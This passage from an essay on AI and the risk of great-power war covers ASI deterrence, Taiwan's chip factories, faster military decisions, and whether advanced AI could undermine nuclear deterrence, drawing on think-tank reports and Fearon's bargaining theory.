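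Deterrence also requires each side to take the danger seriously. The think tank IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely, partly through espionage, but adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If China did not believe in the danger, it would not threaten sabotage, and American developers could race ahead without fearing it.

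*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, whether or not the United States is ahead. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Resilience seems the safer choice for a government that cannot be sure its rival would back down, and it also helps protect against criminals and accidents.

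### Taiwan's chip factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. AI competition could worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which China claimed long before these chips existed.

TSMC's chip factories make a settlement harder to trust. Powell (2006) showed that preventive wars and disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power have the same basic cause. TSMC's output affects that power because a country that controlled it could limit its rival's compute for years. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily believe the other's promise not to do so.

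American export controls may also weaken one of China's reasons not to blockade Taiwan. They already keep the best chips from Chinese companies, so China's AI developers would lose less than American ones if TSMC's factories there stopped. Chinese leaders who thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage might therefore consider a blockade.

However, trying to win the AI race with a blockade would be slow and very damaging to China. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so stopping production would at first preserve America's lead in compute. Much of China's industry outside AI also needs Taiwanese chips, and a blockade could bring the United States into a war. AI is therefore a poor reason to start a conflict over Taiwan, but it could still affect the timing if Chinese leaders already wanted one.

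Mueller points out that even in a war that began for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or to weaken its economy and armed forces.

### Faster military decisions

AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if neither side wanted war. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (2026). The interviewees warned that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and make going to war politically easier, for instance if machines replaced soldiers.

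Shorter decision times matter most when there is an advantage in striking first. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning 100 units, and war costs each side 10. Each side then needs at least 55 units to accept peace, but together that makes 110, more than the 100 available. If the chance is 55 percent, each side needs only 45, so a settlement is possible, but the range of acceptable settlements is half as wide as it would be with no first-strike advantage. Fearon doubts that the first case occurs in practice, since even the leaders of 1914 did not reason this way. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle.

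Governments might also let machines make some of the decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear launch decisions, as a precedent, and think automation could appeal to a weaker country that is losing ground. But an AI system could miss something a person would grasp intuitively, or an enemy could trick it. Keeping humans in control of nuclear launches removes only part of this danger, because they may still rely on an AI system to detect an attack.

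Smaller wars could speed up the adoption of military AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that armies use such wars to test new systems, and that foreign powers learn from the results. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. During the Cold War, leaders often had hours to decide how to respond when their allies got into trouble, and Kempkey and colleagues think this helped keep proxy wars from growing. They forecast whether the risk of a great-power war will rise or fall, but not by how much.

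AI could also make leaders more cautious. In his essay for the Perry World House collection, Fearon notes that commanders who fear hidden cyberattacks on their own systems cannot be confident that a complicated operation will work. He also expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

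Fearon argues more broadly that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely attack another. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion. To overcome such protection, a country would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

Destroying every weapon in a first strike would be difficult. If a country had 100 separately hidden weapons and an attacker had a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 percent. The attacker could not rehearse the operation under realistic conditions, so it could not be sure that the 99 percent estimate was right. The calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. A cyberattack on the command system could disable many weapons at once,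 but Fearon thinks the effect would probably be temporary and that rigorous isolation from outside networks would make such attacks much harder.

A perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it across a border or carrying it in an underwater drone. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. If AI improved those defences, countries would probably develop more weapons of this kind, which would preserve nuclear deterrence but create another arms race.

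Pruet and colleagues test this argument with an example. If AI made research on underwater sensors ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The first of America's new Columbia-class submarines might then become easy to find long before they are due to retire. Fearon relays one possible answer, moving missile submarines into lakes such as Superior in North America or Baikal in Russia, where enemy vessels could not follow. Some countermeasure will probably always exist, but a country needs time to put it in place, and a rival might be tempted to act first.

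Fearon makes a strong case that AGI would not let its owner conquer a nuclear power. His case is less reassuring if leaders mistakenly believe that AGI would. He accepts that fear of a first strike could be dangerous in a severe crisis, even if the strike would fail.

### Would faster development be safer?

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that getting through this period quickly could be safer than prolonging it, provided governments can observe one another's progress. Published tests, records of computing use and the energy consumption of data centres could help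 them do this. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

The argument works best for wars that start from a misunderstanding, as when Russia underestimated Japan in 1904. It does not solve the commitment problem, in which both sides understand the situation perfectly and still fight. Speed makes that problem worse, because concessions cannot offset a sudden shift in power.

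Openness and speed are also hard to combine. Kreps acknowledges that a government that expects a decisive advantage has reason to hide its progress, and a company in a hurry may not want to wait for outside inspectors. Governments could adopt the monitoring she recommends without speeding up. This would reduce misunderstandings and leave more time for concessions.
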